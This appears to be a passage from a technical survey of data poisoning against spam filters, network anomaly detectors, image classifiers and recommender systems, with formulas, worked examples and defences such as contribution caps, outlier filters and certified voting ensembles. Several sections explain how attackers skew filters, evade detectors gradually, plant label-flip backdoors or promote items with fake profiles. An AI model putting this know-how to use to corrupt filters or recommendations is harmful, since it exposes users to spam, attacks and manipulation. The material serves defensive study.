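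Vassilev and colleagues also describe a case at VirusTotal, a service that collects suspicious files and checks them with many antivirus programs. Their source is MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Someone submitted many similar but not identical samples of one family of ransomware (software that locks a victim's files and demands payment) through a popular sharing platform. Vassilev and colleagues say this was meant to make classifiers get that family wrong. Their summary does not include the submitter's identity or the number of antivirus products fooled. The motive is less certain than the submissions, because criminals often upload altered malware just to check whether antivirus programs still detect it.

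In March 2025, Vassilev and colleagues listed only three real-world poisoning cases: Tay, Gmail and VirusTotal. Attacks may be more common than this short list suggests, because a company has little reason to publicise a successful attack on its filter.

Malware changes over time, so some operators help keep their classifiers up to date by running a drift detector, a separate program that checks whether new files still resemble the classifier's training data. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) point out that researchers had mostly attacked the classifiers, so it was unclear what happens when a drift detector works alongside one. They studied evasion and poisoning against the detector alone and against the combination. Their study is experimental and does not document an attack on a working service.

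### Worm signatures and spam filters

In the founding experiments on skewing, in 2006, Newsome, Karp and Song devised attacks on Polygraph, a program that learned to recognise computer worms that alter their own code as they spread. One part of Polygraph looked for features that all the captured copies of a worm had in common and combined them into a signature. Traffic counted as the worm only if it contained every feature in the signature.

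The attacker could therefore put unnecessary features into the early copies. Suppose a worm needs feature A to work, but all the captured copies also contain B and C. The signature then requires A, B and C, and later copies escape it by leaving out C. Every label in this attack is correct, since the captured copies are all worms.

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, summarise this work and attacks with the opposite aim. Chung and Mok, for example, attacked Autograph, which wrote blocking rules based on the traffic of suspicious computers. Their attacker made a computer look suspicious, then sent traffic from it that resembled legitimate traffic. Autograph then wrote rules that blocked legitimate users.

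In 2008, Nelson and colleagues applied a similar idea to SpamBayes, a free spam filter with over 700,000 downloads. They assumed that an organisation retrained the filter periodically, for example weekly, on all the mail its members received. The attacker could send mail but not change labels, and all the attack mail entered the training set correctly labelled as spam.

SpamBayes gives each word a score. Before an adjustment for rare words, the score is:

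$$P(w)=\frac{s_w}{s_w+h_w}$$

Here *s_w* is the fraction of spam messages that contain the word *w*, and *h_w* is the fraction of legitimate messages that contain it. A score near 1 suggests spam. In an invented example, the word "invoice" appears in 5 of 5,000 spam messages and 50 of 5,000 legitimate ones. Its score is 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.01), or about 0.09. If an attacker sends 101 more spam messages that all contain the word, it appears in 106 of 5,101 spam messages and its score rises to 0.68. A legitimate email about an invoice is now more likely to end up in the spam folder.

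The researchers did this to a large part of the English vocabulary at once, using 90,000 common words from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups. They started with 10,000 training messages, half of them spam. When attack messages made up 1% of the training set, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. A spammer could gain because users who keep losing legitimate mail are likely to turn the filter off.

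The attacker supplied more data than that 1% suggests. Nelson and colleagues report that when attack messages made up 2% of the training set, they contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail. An operator who checked message lengths would probably have noticed the attack.

Earlier work had found a milder effect. According to Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), in 2004 Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam they used to train and test a filter. The share of messages marked as spam that really were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

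Nelson and colleagues also tested a targeted attack, in which a company wants to stop a customer from seeing a rival's bid. The attacker guesses some of the words in the bid and sends spam containing them. They added 300 attack messages to a mailbox of 5,000. When the attacker guessed only 30% of the words correctly, the filter's classification changed for 60% of the targeted messages, though this percentage is imprecise because there were just 20 targets. An attack of this kind would be much harder to spot than one that disrupts everybody's mail.

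### Gradual poisoning of a network detector

The spam experiments measured the damage after a single round of training. *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) also studied the effects of many rounds. The target was a detector that looks for unusual surges in traffic on a backbone network, the high-capacity links between an internet provider's main sites. A surge may be a denial-of-service attack, which floods a victim with traffic.

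The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), a method that finds the few patterns that explain most of the variation in a dataset. It treats traffic that fits these patterns as normal and raises an alarm if the patterns leave too much of the traffic unexplained. In the experiments, the detector retrained every week on the previous week's traffic, after discarding anything it had flagged.

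In the week before flooding one route through the network, the attacker added junk traffic to that route, mostly when it was already busy, which made its traffic vary more. Since PCA finds the patterns with the most variation, its model of normal traffic came to include large swings on that route, so the later flood stood out less.

Rubinstein and colleagues tested this on 2004 traffic data from Abilene, a backbone network with 12 main sites. Without poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of simulated floods. After one week of junk traffic that raised average traffic on the affected links by 10%, it missed 28%. This attacker could see only the traffic on the link where the junk entered. An attacker who could see the whole network, including its future traffic, raised the miss rate to 38%, but the researchers considered such an attacker unrealistic. In a shorter report on the same project, *Evading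 Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008), the team found that 4% extra traffic doubled the share of missed floods.

In the gradual version, the attacker increased the junk traffic a little each week. With growth of 5% a week, the detector missed 50% of floods after three weeks, and with growth of 15% it missed more than 70%. Discarding flagged traffic gave little protection, because at growth rates of 5% or less the detector removed only about 5% of the junk each week. At 15% it removed much more at first, but after a month enough had got through to skew it.

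The researchers used simulated traffic for the gradual attack because the real traffic changed so much from week to week that the detector did not work consistently even without an attacker. They argued that the detector's failure was more worrying because the simulated traffic was steady and should have been easy to handle. That is a fair argument, but we can't infer from it how quickly the attack would work on a real network.

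The gradual attack may also save less traffic than it seems to. Growth of 5% a week compounds to about 16% over three weeks, while an attacker working in a single week needed roughly 18% to make the detector miss half of the floods. The main benefit to the attacker is probably that no single week looks very different from the one before.

The team also built a detector that measures variation using medians, which a few extreme values cannot easily distort. Poisoning affected this detector much less.

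### How the attacker's share limits the shift

In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) calculated how far an attacker could push a simpler detector that updates after each new data point. The detector keeps an average of recent normal data, called the centre, and flags anything outside a fixed radius around it. It treats data within the radius as normal and uses it to update the centre.

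For example, suppose a detector looks only at the length of requests to a website. The average length over 100 requests is 500 characters and the radius is 100, so the limit is 600. An attacker who wants the detector to accept a malicious request of 650 characters first sends a harmless request of exactly 600. This request is 100 above the average and has a weight of one in 100, so it raises the average by 1 and the limit to 601. After 50 requests, each right at the current limit, the average is 550 and the detector accepts the malicious request.

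If the detector retrained only once, the limit could not rise above 700, even if the attacker supplied all the data, because the detector would reject every request longer than 600 characters. Repeated retraining removes this ceiling. Kloft and Laskov showed that after *i* attack points, a detector that averages over *n* points has shifted by *i/n* radii.

The attack is much slower if the detector keeps all its old data, because each new point counts for less. The centre shifts by at most ln(1 + *i/n*) radii. To move it three radii, an attacker would need at least 19 times as many points as the original training set contains, compared with three times as many if the detector discards old data. But a detector that keeps everything also adapts very slowly to legitimate changes in the data, which defeats the purpose of retraining.

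These calculations assume that the attacker supplies all the new data. Now suppose that the attacker supplies only a share ν and honest users supply the rest. Let *D* be the distance that the centre has already moved, measured in radii. An attack point pushes the centre forward by 1/*n*. An honest point lies, on average, at the original centre, so it pulls the centre back by *D*/*n*. The expected change from the next point is therefore:

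$$\frac{\nu-(1-\nu)D}{n}$$

The pull back towards the original centre gets stronger as the centre moves away. The two forces balance when the expression equals zero, which gives the largest expected shift:

$$D_{\max}=\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

An attacker with 5% of the data can shift the centre by only about 0.053 radii on average, no matter how long the attack lasts. In the website example, the average would rise by about 5 characters, far too little for the classifier to accept the malicious request.

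Kloft and Laskov tested this on 2,950 real web requests and 20 types of attack on web servers. The malicious requests lay between 0.058 and 0.179 radii beyond the detector's boundary, so the formula predicts that an attacker would need between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic to get them accepted. For one attack type with a predicted threshold of 15.2%, a simulated attack failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%. The cap thus works best when harmful data is far from normal data, since an attack near the boundary may need only a small share of the traffic.

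The formula also holds only if the detector keeps accepting honest data. If the centre moves far enough, some honest requests fall outside the radius and no longer pull it back, so the attacker can move it faster. Kloft and Laskov therefore proposed measuring the false alarm rate on normal traffic. If the rate exceeds a set limit, the operator stops the updates and restores an earlier, safe version. With a limit of 0.5%, the bound for an attacker with 5% of the data rises only from 0.053 to 0.058 radii. To estimate the rate reliably, the operator may have to hold new data for a period such as 24 hours before training on it.

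The proof applies only to this type of detector, so Google can't use it to work out how many false reports Gmail could withstand. But it is a strong argument for limiting each group's share of the training data, because without a limit a patient attacker can move this detector as far as they like.

### Limiting what each account can contribute

Bursztein recommended that operators prevent a small group of users or IP addresses from supplying a large fraction of the training data. Operators can cap the number of examples from each user or give each additional example from the same user less weight. He also warned against giving too much weight to users' reports of the filter's mistakes.

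Suppose that 10,000 ordinary users each file one report, and 50 hostile accounts each file 200. Half of all reports then come from hostile accounts. If the provider counts at most five reports per account, the hostile total falls to 250, or about 2.4% of the 10,250 reports counted. In Kloft and Laskov's model, this cap would reduce the largest expected shift from one radius to 0.025 of a radius.

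Attackers can respond by using more accounts:

| Hostile accounts | Hostile share without a cap | Hostile share with a cap of five |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 2.4% |
| 200 | 80% | 9.1% |
| 500 | 91% | 20% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 50% |

With the cap, the attackers need 40 times as many accounts to submit half of the reports again. Whether that stops them depends on what an account costs. Bursztein observed that limits on accounts and IP addresses had helped create an active black market in both. A cap therefore mainly makes attacks more expensive, and it works better if the provider also makes fake accounts hard to create. Hijacked accounts are a harder problem because they belong to real people and may have years of normal activity.

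Giving less weight to each successive report from the same account has a similar effect. If an account's second report counts for half, its third for a third and so on, 200 reports add up to about 5.9 full ones. The 50 hostile accounts would then have a share of about 2.9%. This method still gives some weight to every report from an honest user who reports a lot of spam, whereas a strict cap ignores everything after the fifth.

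Both methods can fail if the provider checks only the total, because all 250 hostile reports may concern one new type of message. If honest users have filed only 200 reports about that type, the hostile accounts supply 56% of its labels. Providers can reduce this risk by also limiting shares within groups of similar messages, but they must first decide which messages are similar.

In the SpamBayes experiment, capping the number of messages would still have let very long emails dominate the word counts. A provider whose filter learns from words would also need to limit how much one message can contribute.

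### Testing a new model before release

Contribution limits reduce the amount of poisoned training data, but some will get through. Bursztein recommended two further checks on the finished model.

Engineers can compare a newly retrained model with the previous one on the same traffic. In a dark launch, the new model classifies live messages in the background while the old one still decides where they go. Engineers can then examine the messages on which the two disagree. If the new model would deliver thousands of messages from senders that the old one blocked, they can investigate before any user is affected. They can also run both models on stored traffic, though it may not include the latest spam, or let the new model handle a small part of the live traffic, which exposes some users to its mistakes.

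A large disagreement between the models doesn't prove an attack, because retraining is meant to change some decisions and a big new spam campaign can justify changing many. Someone has to look at the messages and judge which model is right.

Gradual poisoning is the main weakness of this check. Suppose engineers investigate whenever more than 1% of decisions change, and an attacker changes 0.5% each week. No weekly comparison exceeds the threshold, but after ten weeks up to 5% of decisions could have changed. Also comparing each new model with a trusted version from several months ago would make the drift easier to see. However, legitimate changes build up over that time too, so engineers would have more disagreements to examine.

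The other check is a curated test set, which Bursztein called a "golden dataset". It contains known attacks and normal content, which a new model must classify accurately before engineers release it. Because the set doesn't change with every retraining, it can reveal slow damage that weekly comparisons miss. As with the per-class tests, its labels must come from people the operator trusts.

The test set must also contain enough examples of each kind of message. Suppose a poisoned filter has started to miss 5% of phishing emails that imitate a certain bank. If the test set has 20 typical examples of these emails, the chance that the filter catches all of them is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. With 100 examples, the chance falls to 0.6%. If the set has none, the filter can pass the test no matter how many of these emails it misses.

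Engineers therefore have to keep adding new kinds of attack to the set, which will always lag behind the latest ones. If a new model fails the test, they can keep the old one running, but they still have to find the training examples that caused the failure.

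## Removing poisoned data and proving limits on the damage

Contribution caps can keep poison out and release tests can stop a damaged model from going live, but engineers still need to deal with bad examples already in the training set. Some defences delete or relabel suspicious examples. Robust training keeps most of the data but reduces the influence of bad examples. Certificates prove that a particular prediction cannot change if at most a stated number of training examples are poisoned.

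### Testing each example for harm

Along with their attacks on SpamBayes, Nelson and colleagues proposed one of the first cleaning methods, Reject on Negative Impact (RONI). As Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) summarise it in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, the defender trains one model on a set of trusted examples and another on the same set plus a single untrusted example. If the extra example makes the model clearly worse, for instance by lowering its accuracy on messages with known labels, the defender rejects it. Otherwise, the example is added to the training data.

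Poisoned examples that do their damage as a group can pass this test. In the averaging filter, for example, adding one spam message that scores 8 and is labeled "legitimate" moves the boundary from 5 to 5.03. If no test message scores between 5 and 5.03, accuracy stays the same and the added message passes. Twenty such messages can each pass when tested separately but together move the boundary to 5.5.

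RONI also requires training a new model for each example, which takes a lot of computation for a provider with millions of reports. It can miss a targeted attack if the test messages don't include the kind of mail the attacker cares about.

### Filtering out unusual examples

Outlier filters need no trusted data. They give every training example a score for how unusual it looks, and the defender discards the highest scorers and trains on the rest. Koh and colleagues tested five such scores:

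- the distance from the average of the example's class
- the same distance, measured only along the line between the two class averages
- the loss, which is how badly a model trained on all the data fits the example
- the distance from the few patterns that explain most of the data, as in the network detector that used PCA
- the distance to the example's fifth-nearest neighbour

In each case they discarded the most unusual 5% of each class. None of the existing attacks they tried got past these filters, so they designed three new ones that could. With 3% poisoned data, the new attacks raised the error of a linear SVM from 3% to 24% on the Enron emails and from 12% to 29% on IMDB film reviews.

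The filter based on neighbours failed because poisoned examples that lie close together make one another look normal. The filters based on averages are harder to distort with so little data, but an attacker who knows their cutoffs can choose examples that fall just inside them. The loss filter measures loss with a model already trained on the poisoned data. If the attack works, that model fits the poisoned examples well, so their loss is low.

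Koh and colleagues' conclusion that simple cleaning defences fail is right for the attacker they studied, who knew the clean training data, the test data and the defender's methods. But the loss filter greatly reduced the damage when the defender's training procedure differed from the one the attacker had assumed. Attacks that only flipped labels on real examples were also much weaker than attacks that designed the examples. A filter is therefore worth running against ordinary abuse, but a provider can't count on it to stop a well-informed attacker.

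### Comparing labels with those of similar examples

An email with a false label can look completely ordinary, so a filter that looks only at its contents has nothing to find. Another approach is to compare its label with the labels of similar messages. For each example *i*, the defender finds the *k* most similar examples and calculates the share that carry a different label:

$$d(i)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\in N_k(i)}\mathbb{1}[y_j\neq y_i]$$

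Here *N_k(i)* is the set of neighbours and *y* is the label in the training set. If 18 of a message's 20 neighbours have the other label, *d* is 0.9. The defender can then delete the message or give it the neighbours' label. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) describes both responses as common. Relabelling preserves scarce data, but if attackers have mislabelled most of a neighbourhood, it replaces the remaining correct labels with false ones.

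The result also depends on how the defender measures similarity. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (October 2026), Dey and Islam tested this on a backdoor attack that flips 1,500 of the 50,000 labels in CIFAR-10 and changes nothing else. In one version, the trained network classified 94.7% of dog pictures containing the trigger as cats.

Dey and Islam ran the same neighbour check on several sets of features. They measured the chance that it rates a random flipped example as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The check scored 0.546 with features from the network trained on the poisoned labels, and 0.967 with features from DINOv2, a public image model not trained on these labels. It scored 0.995 with features from the same network trained on clean labels, so the network's design was not the problem. The poisoned network had learned to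 call the mislabelled dogs cats, and so represented them as similar to cats. An email provider that checks user reports with its own filter's features could miss false reports for the same reason.

They then deleted the suspicious pictures and retrained the network. Their best method compared each picture with the average of each class, using DINOv2 features. They set it against SPECTRE, an established defence that looks for poison in the features of the poisoned network:

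| Attack | Defence | Pictures deleted | Accuracy after retraining | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks classified as deer | None | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Trucks classified as deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Trucks classified as deer | Class averages | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dogs classified as cats | None | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dogs classified as cats | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
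| Dogs classified as cats | Class averages | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

A good detection score did not guarantee a safe model. On the dog pictures, a standard tool for finding label errors scored slightly higher than the method based on class averages (0.959 against 0.951). But when each deleted the same number of pictures, the attack still worked 67.3% of the time with the standard tool and 25.7% with class averages. The detection score covers the whole ranking of 50,000 pictures, while the defender deletes only those at the top.

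The check based on class averages also did badly against an attacker who knew about it, finding only 1.4% of the flips when Dey and Islam chose them to evade it. The simpler neighbour check found 58.5% of the same flips, but switching to it did not clearly improve the retrained model in a follow-up test.

These results all come from one dataset, one network design and one working trigger. DINOv2 had also learned from web images that resemble those in CIFAR-10, and a provider may not have an equally good source of independent features for its own messages.

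### Training that tolerates bad examples

Robust training accepts that some poison will get past the filters. Trimmed losses are a simple form of it. The defender supplies the training data and a guess ε at the share that is poisoned, and the algorithm looks for a classifier and a subset *S* of the data that fit each other well:

$$\min_{f}\;\min_{|S|=(1-\varepsilon)n}\;\sum_{i\in S}\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)$$

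In practice, the method trains a classifier, sets aside the examples that fit worst, retrains on the rest and repeats until the subset stops changing. Because it chooses the subset afresh each time, it can recover from a poor first model. But it shares the loss filter's weakness, since it never sets aside poison that the corrupted model fits well. Overestimating the amount of poison also makes it discard honest but unusual examples.

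The defender can instead give suspicious examples less weight. Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues (2020) did this for SVMs in *Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks*. They weighted each example by an estimate of how much more likely its surroundings were to come from clean data than from attacked data. The method reduced classification errors by about 10% on average. It depends on knowing what attacked data looks like, so examples from a new kind of attack may receive too much weight.

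An ensemble, such as a random forest, combines the answers of many models. In a common version called bagging, each model trains on a random sample of the data. One poisoned example can end up in many samples, so an attacker may influence a large share of the models with only a few examples.

Adversarial training attacks a model during training to prepare it for real attacks. For label poisoning, a simulated attacker flips the labels that would most mislead the current model, the model trains on the result, and the two steps repeat. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) mentions methods that create poison during training and add it to the training batches, and Dey and Islam list adversarial training among recent defences against label flipping. In 2018, Koh and colleagues had written that this kind of defence had no counterpart for poisoning. The model should become harder to mislead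 with similar flips, but the method offers no guarantee against attacks unlike the simulated ones.

### A certificate from 50 separate models

The methods described so far can do well in tests and still fail against a new attack. A certificate holds against every attack up to a stated size, including attacks not yet invented.

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, obtained certificates by splitting an ensemble's training set into separate parts and training one model on each. A fixed calculation on the example itself decides which part it joins, so adding one example can't move any of the others. All the models vote on how to classify an input.

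Suppose 50 models vote 35 to 15 that a message is spam. Each example an attacker inserts joins only one part of the training data, so it can change at most one model's vote, making the count 34 to 16. Nine inserted examples can reduce the majority to 26 to 24 at worst, and the message is still classified as spam. A tenth could produce a tie. The certificate is therefore nine, or ten if the rule for breaking ties favours "spam".

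In general, if the winner has *n₁* votes and the runner-up has *n₂*, the prediction survives *r* changes, where:

$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2-t}{2}\right\rfloor$$

Here *t* is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. Deleting an example also counts as one change. Flipping a label counts as two, because it removes one example and inserts another, possibly in a different part, so a certificate of nine changes covers only four flipped labels.

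Levine and Feizi also designed a version for attackers who can change only labels. Since the examples are trustworthy, every model can learn useful features from all of them, and the method needs to divide only the labels. It ignores the label when assigning an example to a part, so flipping a label counts as one change.

The table gives their results on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy is the ensemble's accuracy without an attack. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the ensemble classifies correctly and with a large enough certificate. The last column shows the largest attack at which certified accuracy is at least 50%.

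| Protection against | Parts | Average accuracy of one model | Clean accuracy of the ensemble | Changes tolerated at 50% certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertions and deletions | 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| Insertions and deletions | 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| Insertions and deletions | 1,000 | 23.20% | 44.52% | None |
| Label flips only | 50 | 89.06% | 90.89% | 25 |
| Label flips only | 250 | 86.25% | 90.33% | 124 |
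| Label flips only | 1,000 | 75.83% | 89.02% | 392 |

Splitting the data makes each model less accurate. With 50 parts, each model is trained on only about 1,000 of the 50,000 pictures, and voting recovers only some of the lost accuracy. The certificate can never exceed half the number of models, so stronger guarantees require more parts, which leaves less data in each. Beyond some point the models become so inaccurate that the certificates shrink too.

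Much less accuracy is lost on simpler data. On MNIST's handwritten digits, with the training data split into 3,000 parts, clean accuracy was 93.36%, and the predictions for half of the test images could withstand 509 insertions or deletions in the training data.

The results for label flips look more practical, but spammers often write the messages as well as mislabelling them. The weaker guarantee would then apply, and nine insertions are only 0.018% of the CIFAR-10 training set. The limit is also on examples rather than people, so if a provider accepts five reports from each account, two hostile accounts can exceed it by supplying ten.

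According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), these certificates also cover backdoors, as long as the trigger wouldn't work without poisoned training data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) presents a way to strengthen the certificates by reusing each example in several models, following a fixed plan.

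There may not be room for much more improvement. Under the Lethal Dose Conjecture, if a learner needs at least *n* clean examples to classify an input correctly, a training set of *N* examples can tolerate only on the order of *N*/*n* poisoned ones. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) shows that if the conjecture is true, both voting methods come within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided they use the learner that needs the least data. Much larger certificates would then require models that learn from fewer examples.

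### When there are few labels to divide

User feedback often provides few labels, which makes splitting them harder. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in networks of linked items, such as papers that cite each other. On the Cora-ML dataset, an ordinary model reached an accuracy of about 79%. When the labels were divided into 80 parts, each model had only around ten labels for seven classes, and the ensemble's accuracy fell to about 40%.

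To remedy this, they had each model guess more labels. Each model first spread its few labels along the links to neighbouring items, then added its own most confident predictions. It used only the labels in its own part, so a false label could still affect only one vote. This brought accuracy back to around 80% and produced much stronger certificates.

The method works only if linked items usually belong to the same class. Email providers also have many unlabelled messages, but they would need a reliable way to link messages of the same class.

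### Certificates from random label noise

Randomised smoothing certifies a prediction by adding noise to the training labels. The defender flips each label with probability *q*, trains a classifier and records its prediction, then repeats this many times and takes the majority prediction as the final answer. A few labels flipped by an attacker make little difference among so many random flips, so they can't overturn a large majority.

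Let *p* be the share of the noisy classifiers that agree with the majority. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that for two classes, the answer cannot change if the attacker flips at most *r* labels, where:

$$r\le\frac{\log\big(4p(1-p)\big)}{2(1-2q)\log\big(q/(1-q)\big)}$$

If 99% of the classifiers agree, the answer is guaranteed safe against 19 flips when *q* is 0.4, but not against even one when *q* is 0.1. But more noise usually makes the classifiers disagree more. If agreement falls to 90% with *q* still at 0.4, the guarantee covers only six flips. Rosenfeld and colleagues also derived a tighter bound that certifies about twice as many flips but takes longer to compute.

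Training thousands of classifiers would be slow, so the method uses a linear classifier whose output is a weighted sum of the training labels. This makes it possible to bound the effect of the noise mathematically, without random trials. The drawback is that a linear classifier needs good features, and those must come from a source other than the suspect labels.

They tested the method on 1,800 training pictures of dogs and fish. By flipping up to 23 labels, chosen separately for each test picture, an attacker could change an undefended network's answer for more than 99% of the test pictures. The smoothed classifier kept a certified accuracy of 81.3% against the same number of flips. In a test on the digits 1 and 7, its clean accuracy was 94.5%, compared with 99.1% for an undefended model. On CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy was 50% at 175 flips, less than half the number of flips that Levine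 and Feizi's method later withstood at that accuracy.

### Finding the worst set of flips exactly

Voting and smoothing give conservative certificates. A prediction certified against nine changes might stay the same after 50, but the method can't prove it. An exact certificate shows whether any permitted set of flips would change the prediction.

This means solving the attacker's nested problem exactly. Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, a paper presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, found a way to do this for very wide neural networks:

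1. As a network's layers become infinitely wide, training it in a certain way becomes equivalent to training an SVM. The researchers therefore replace the network with that SVM.
2. They replace the SVM's training with equations that its solution must satisfy, which merges the two nested problems into one.
3. They rewrite this problem with linear constraints and yes-or-no variables, including one for the label of each training example.
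4. A standard solver finds the most harmful set of flips. If even that set leaves the prediction unchanged, the prediction is safe.

The proof is exact only for infinitely wide networks. For finite-width networks, the guarantee holds with a probability that increases with width.

On a two-class version of Cora-ML, certified accuracy with 5% of the labels flipped ranged from 22.7% to 79.1%, depending on the type of network. The training set had only ten labels per class, so 5% is a single label. With four labels (20%) flipped, the method could not certify any prediction when the attacker could choose different flips for each item.

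A real attacker has to pick one set of label flips for the whole test set. Under that restriction, more than 40% of predictions stayed the same with 20% of the labels flipped, for all the networks shown. This figure is relevant to operators who want to know how many of their users an attack could harm, while the certificate for a single prediction is more relevant to someone who wants to know whether their own messages are safe.

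The solver's running time can grow exponentially with the number of labels, and Gosch and colleagues put the practical limit at 100 to 200 labels. For now, the method is better suited to comparing network designs on small problems than to protecting a spam filter.

### Why small groups are hard to protect

The NIST taxonomy cites a result by Jagielski and colleagues that, under certain assumptions, no defence can stop poisoning aimed at a subpopulation. As a simplified example, suppose a training set contains 60 similar messages from small charities, half labelled "spam" and half labelled "legitimate". These labels could arise if the messages are legitimate and hostile accounts supplied the 30 "spam" labels, or if the messages are spam and hostile accounts supplied the 30 "legitimate" labels.

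The data is identical in both cases, so a cleaning method or learning algorithm that sees nothing else must treat them the same way, and it will be wrong in one of them. The attacker needs only 30 labels, even if there are many millions of other messages. Certificates remain valid here, but they will be small if the models disagree about the charities' mail. To tell the two cases apart, the provider needs outside information, such as labels from trusted reviewers or evidence about the accounts.

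Even without an attack, defences can mistake honest minorities for poison. Rahman, Hasan and colleagues (2025) measured this in *AntiFLipper*, which studies federated learning, where participants train a shared model without handing over their data. One simple defence excludes participants who report that the model predicts their labels with low accuracy. When there were no attackers but the participants' data differed greatly, this defence excluded an average of 18.3 out of 20 honest participants. The model's accuracy fell to 16.3%, compared with 57.6% with no defence.

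However, some classes are harder to recognise than others. If the shared model recognises 90% of cars but only 50% of trucks, a participant whose pictures are 80% trucks and 20% cars should expect an accuracy of 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58%. Someone with the opposite mix should expect 82%. When Rahman and colleagues compared each participant's accuracy with the figure expected for their mix, the number of wrongly excluded participants fell to zero. Model accuracy was 54.3%, still slightly below the undefended model's.

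This correction works only for differences that the operator has thought to measure. A newsletter in a minority language may differ from most legitimate mail even if the class totals look normal. Trusted examples help only if they include such mail. Koh and colleagues consider it an open question whether a small trusted set can stop attackers without rejecting honest data that differs from the set.

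## Fake users and false ratings in recommender systems

Recommender systems learn from users' ratings, clicks and purchases, so attackers usually poison them by adding fake users. In this fake-profile attack, which the older literature calls shilling, the attacker chooses the fake users' ratings or clicks to change what the system recommends. Sellers have long had a reason to manipulate ratings and feedback. *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* (Lam and Riedl, 2004) mentioned eBay members who bought good feedback from other members. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) described a side market in paid votes on Digg, a site that recommended news articles.

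### How an invented profile affects real users

The simplest target is an item's average rating. If *n* honest ratings average *a* stars, then *m* false five-star ratings raise the average by:

$$\frac{m\,(5-a)}{n+m}$$

Five false 5-star ratings raise the average of a film with 20 ratings from 3.0 to 3.4 stars. If the film has 1,000 ratings, the same five raise its average only to about 3.01, and reaching 3.4 would take 250. Items with few ratings, including every new item, are therefore the easiest to manipulate.

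An average treats all raters alike, so an account with a single rating can shift it. A personalised recommender gives more weight to people who resemble the user, which is why attackers give their fake users other, ordinary-looking ratings as well. One classic method predicts user *u*'s rating of item *i* from the ratings of similar users *v*:

$$\hat r_{ui}=\bar r_u+\frac{\sum_v w_{uv}\,(r_{vi}-\bar r_v)}{\sum_v |w_{uv}|}$$

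Here *r̄* is a user's average rating and *w_uv* measures how closely the past ratings of users *u* and *v* agree. Suppose Alice's average is 3.5 and two similar users each rated an obscure film one star below their own averages. The prediction for Alice is 2.5. If three fake users, just as similar to Alice, then rate the film 1.4 stars above their averages, the prediction rises to about 3.9.

The version that Lam and Riedl tested uses only the 20 people most similar to Alice among those who have rated the item. To count for a popular film, a fake user has to resemble Alice more closely than nearly all of the film's thousands of real raters. An obscure film may have fewer than 20 raters, so almost any fake user who resembles Alice will count.

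Another method compares items instead of users, and predicts Alice's rating of a film by averaging her own ratings of similar films. Fake users can change which films look similar, but their ratings are not included in the average. If Alice gave all of those similar films four stars or fewer, no number of fake users can push the prediction above four.

In matrix factorisation, fake ratings affect predictions by changing the learned numbers that describe items and users' tastes. Suppose fake users rate science-fiction films as a fan would and also give five stars to an unrelated film. The system can reduce its errors by changing that film's numbers from, say, (0.1, 0.3) to (0.9, 0.3), where the first position stands for science fiction. This raises the film's predicted rating by 0.72 stars for a real fan with tastes (0.9, 0.1) and lowers it by 0.4 stars for someone with tastes (−0.5, 0.2).

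Attackers may want to promote an item, demote a rival's item or ruin the recommendations in general. The last is an availability attack, and Lam and Riedl imagined competing shops using it to drive away each other's customers. Most research concerns promotion. Recommendation lists have limited space, so an attacker can also demote an item by promoting others above it.

### The experiments on MovieLens

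Lam and Riedl used 999,799 ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 people from MovieLens, a film recommendation site that their research group ran. They added 25, 50 or 100 fake users to promote or demote 22 chosen films. The attacker could not see individual ratings and, in the simpler version, knew only how ratings were distributed overall. In the better-informed version, the attacker also knew each film's average rating, which many sites display.

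In MovieLens logs, half of all searches for recommendations ended within the first 40 films. Lam and Riedl therefore counted how many of the 22 films appeared in each person's top 40. The table shows the results for 100 better-informed fake users, who made up 1.3% of all users.

| Method | Aim | Average change in predicted rating | Target films in the average top 40, before and after | Increase in the system's average error |
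|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar users | Promote | +1.30 stars | 0.57 → 11.5 | 0.019 stars |
| Similar users | Demote | −0.96 stars | 0.57 → 0.14 | 0.023 stars |
| Similar items | Promote | +0.47 stars | 0.24 → 0.52 | 0.010 stars |
| Similar items | Demote | −0.36 stars | 0.24 → 0.07 | 0.014 stars |

The method based on similar users was very vulnerable. Even 25 fake users of the simpler type raised the average number of target films in its top 40 from 0.57 to about 4.6, so Lam and Riedl recommended the item-based method. *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering* later found nearest-neighbour methods, which rely on such similarity scores, similarly vulnerable and proposed more robust alternatives.

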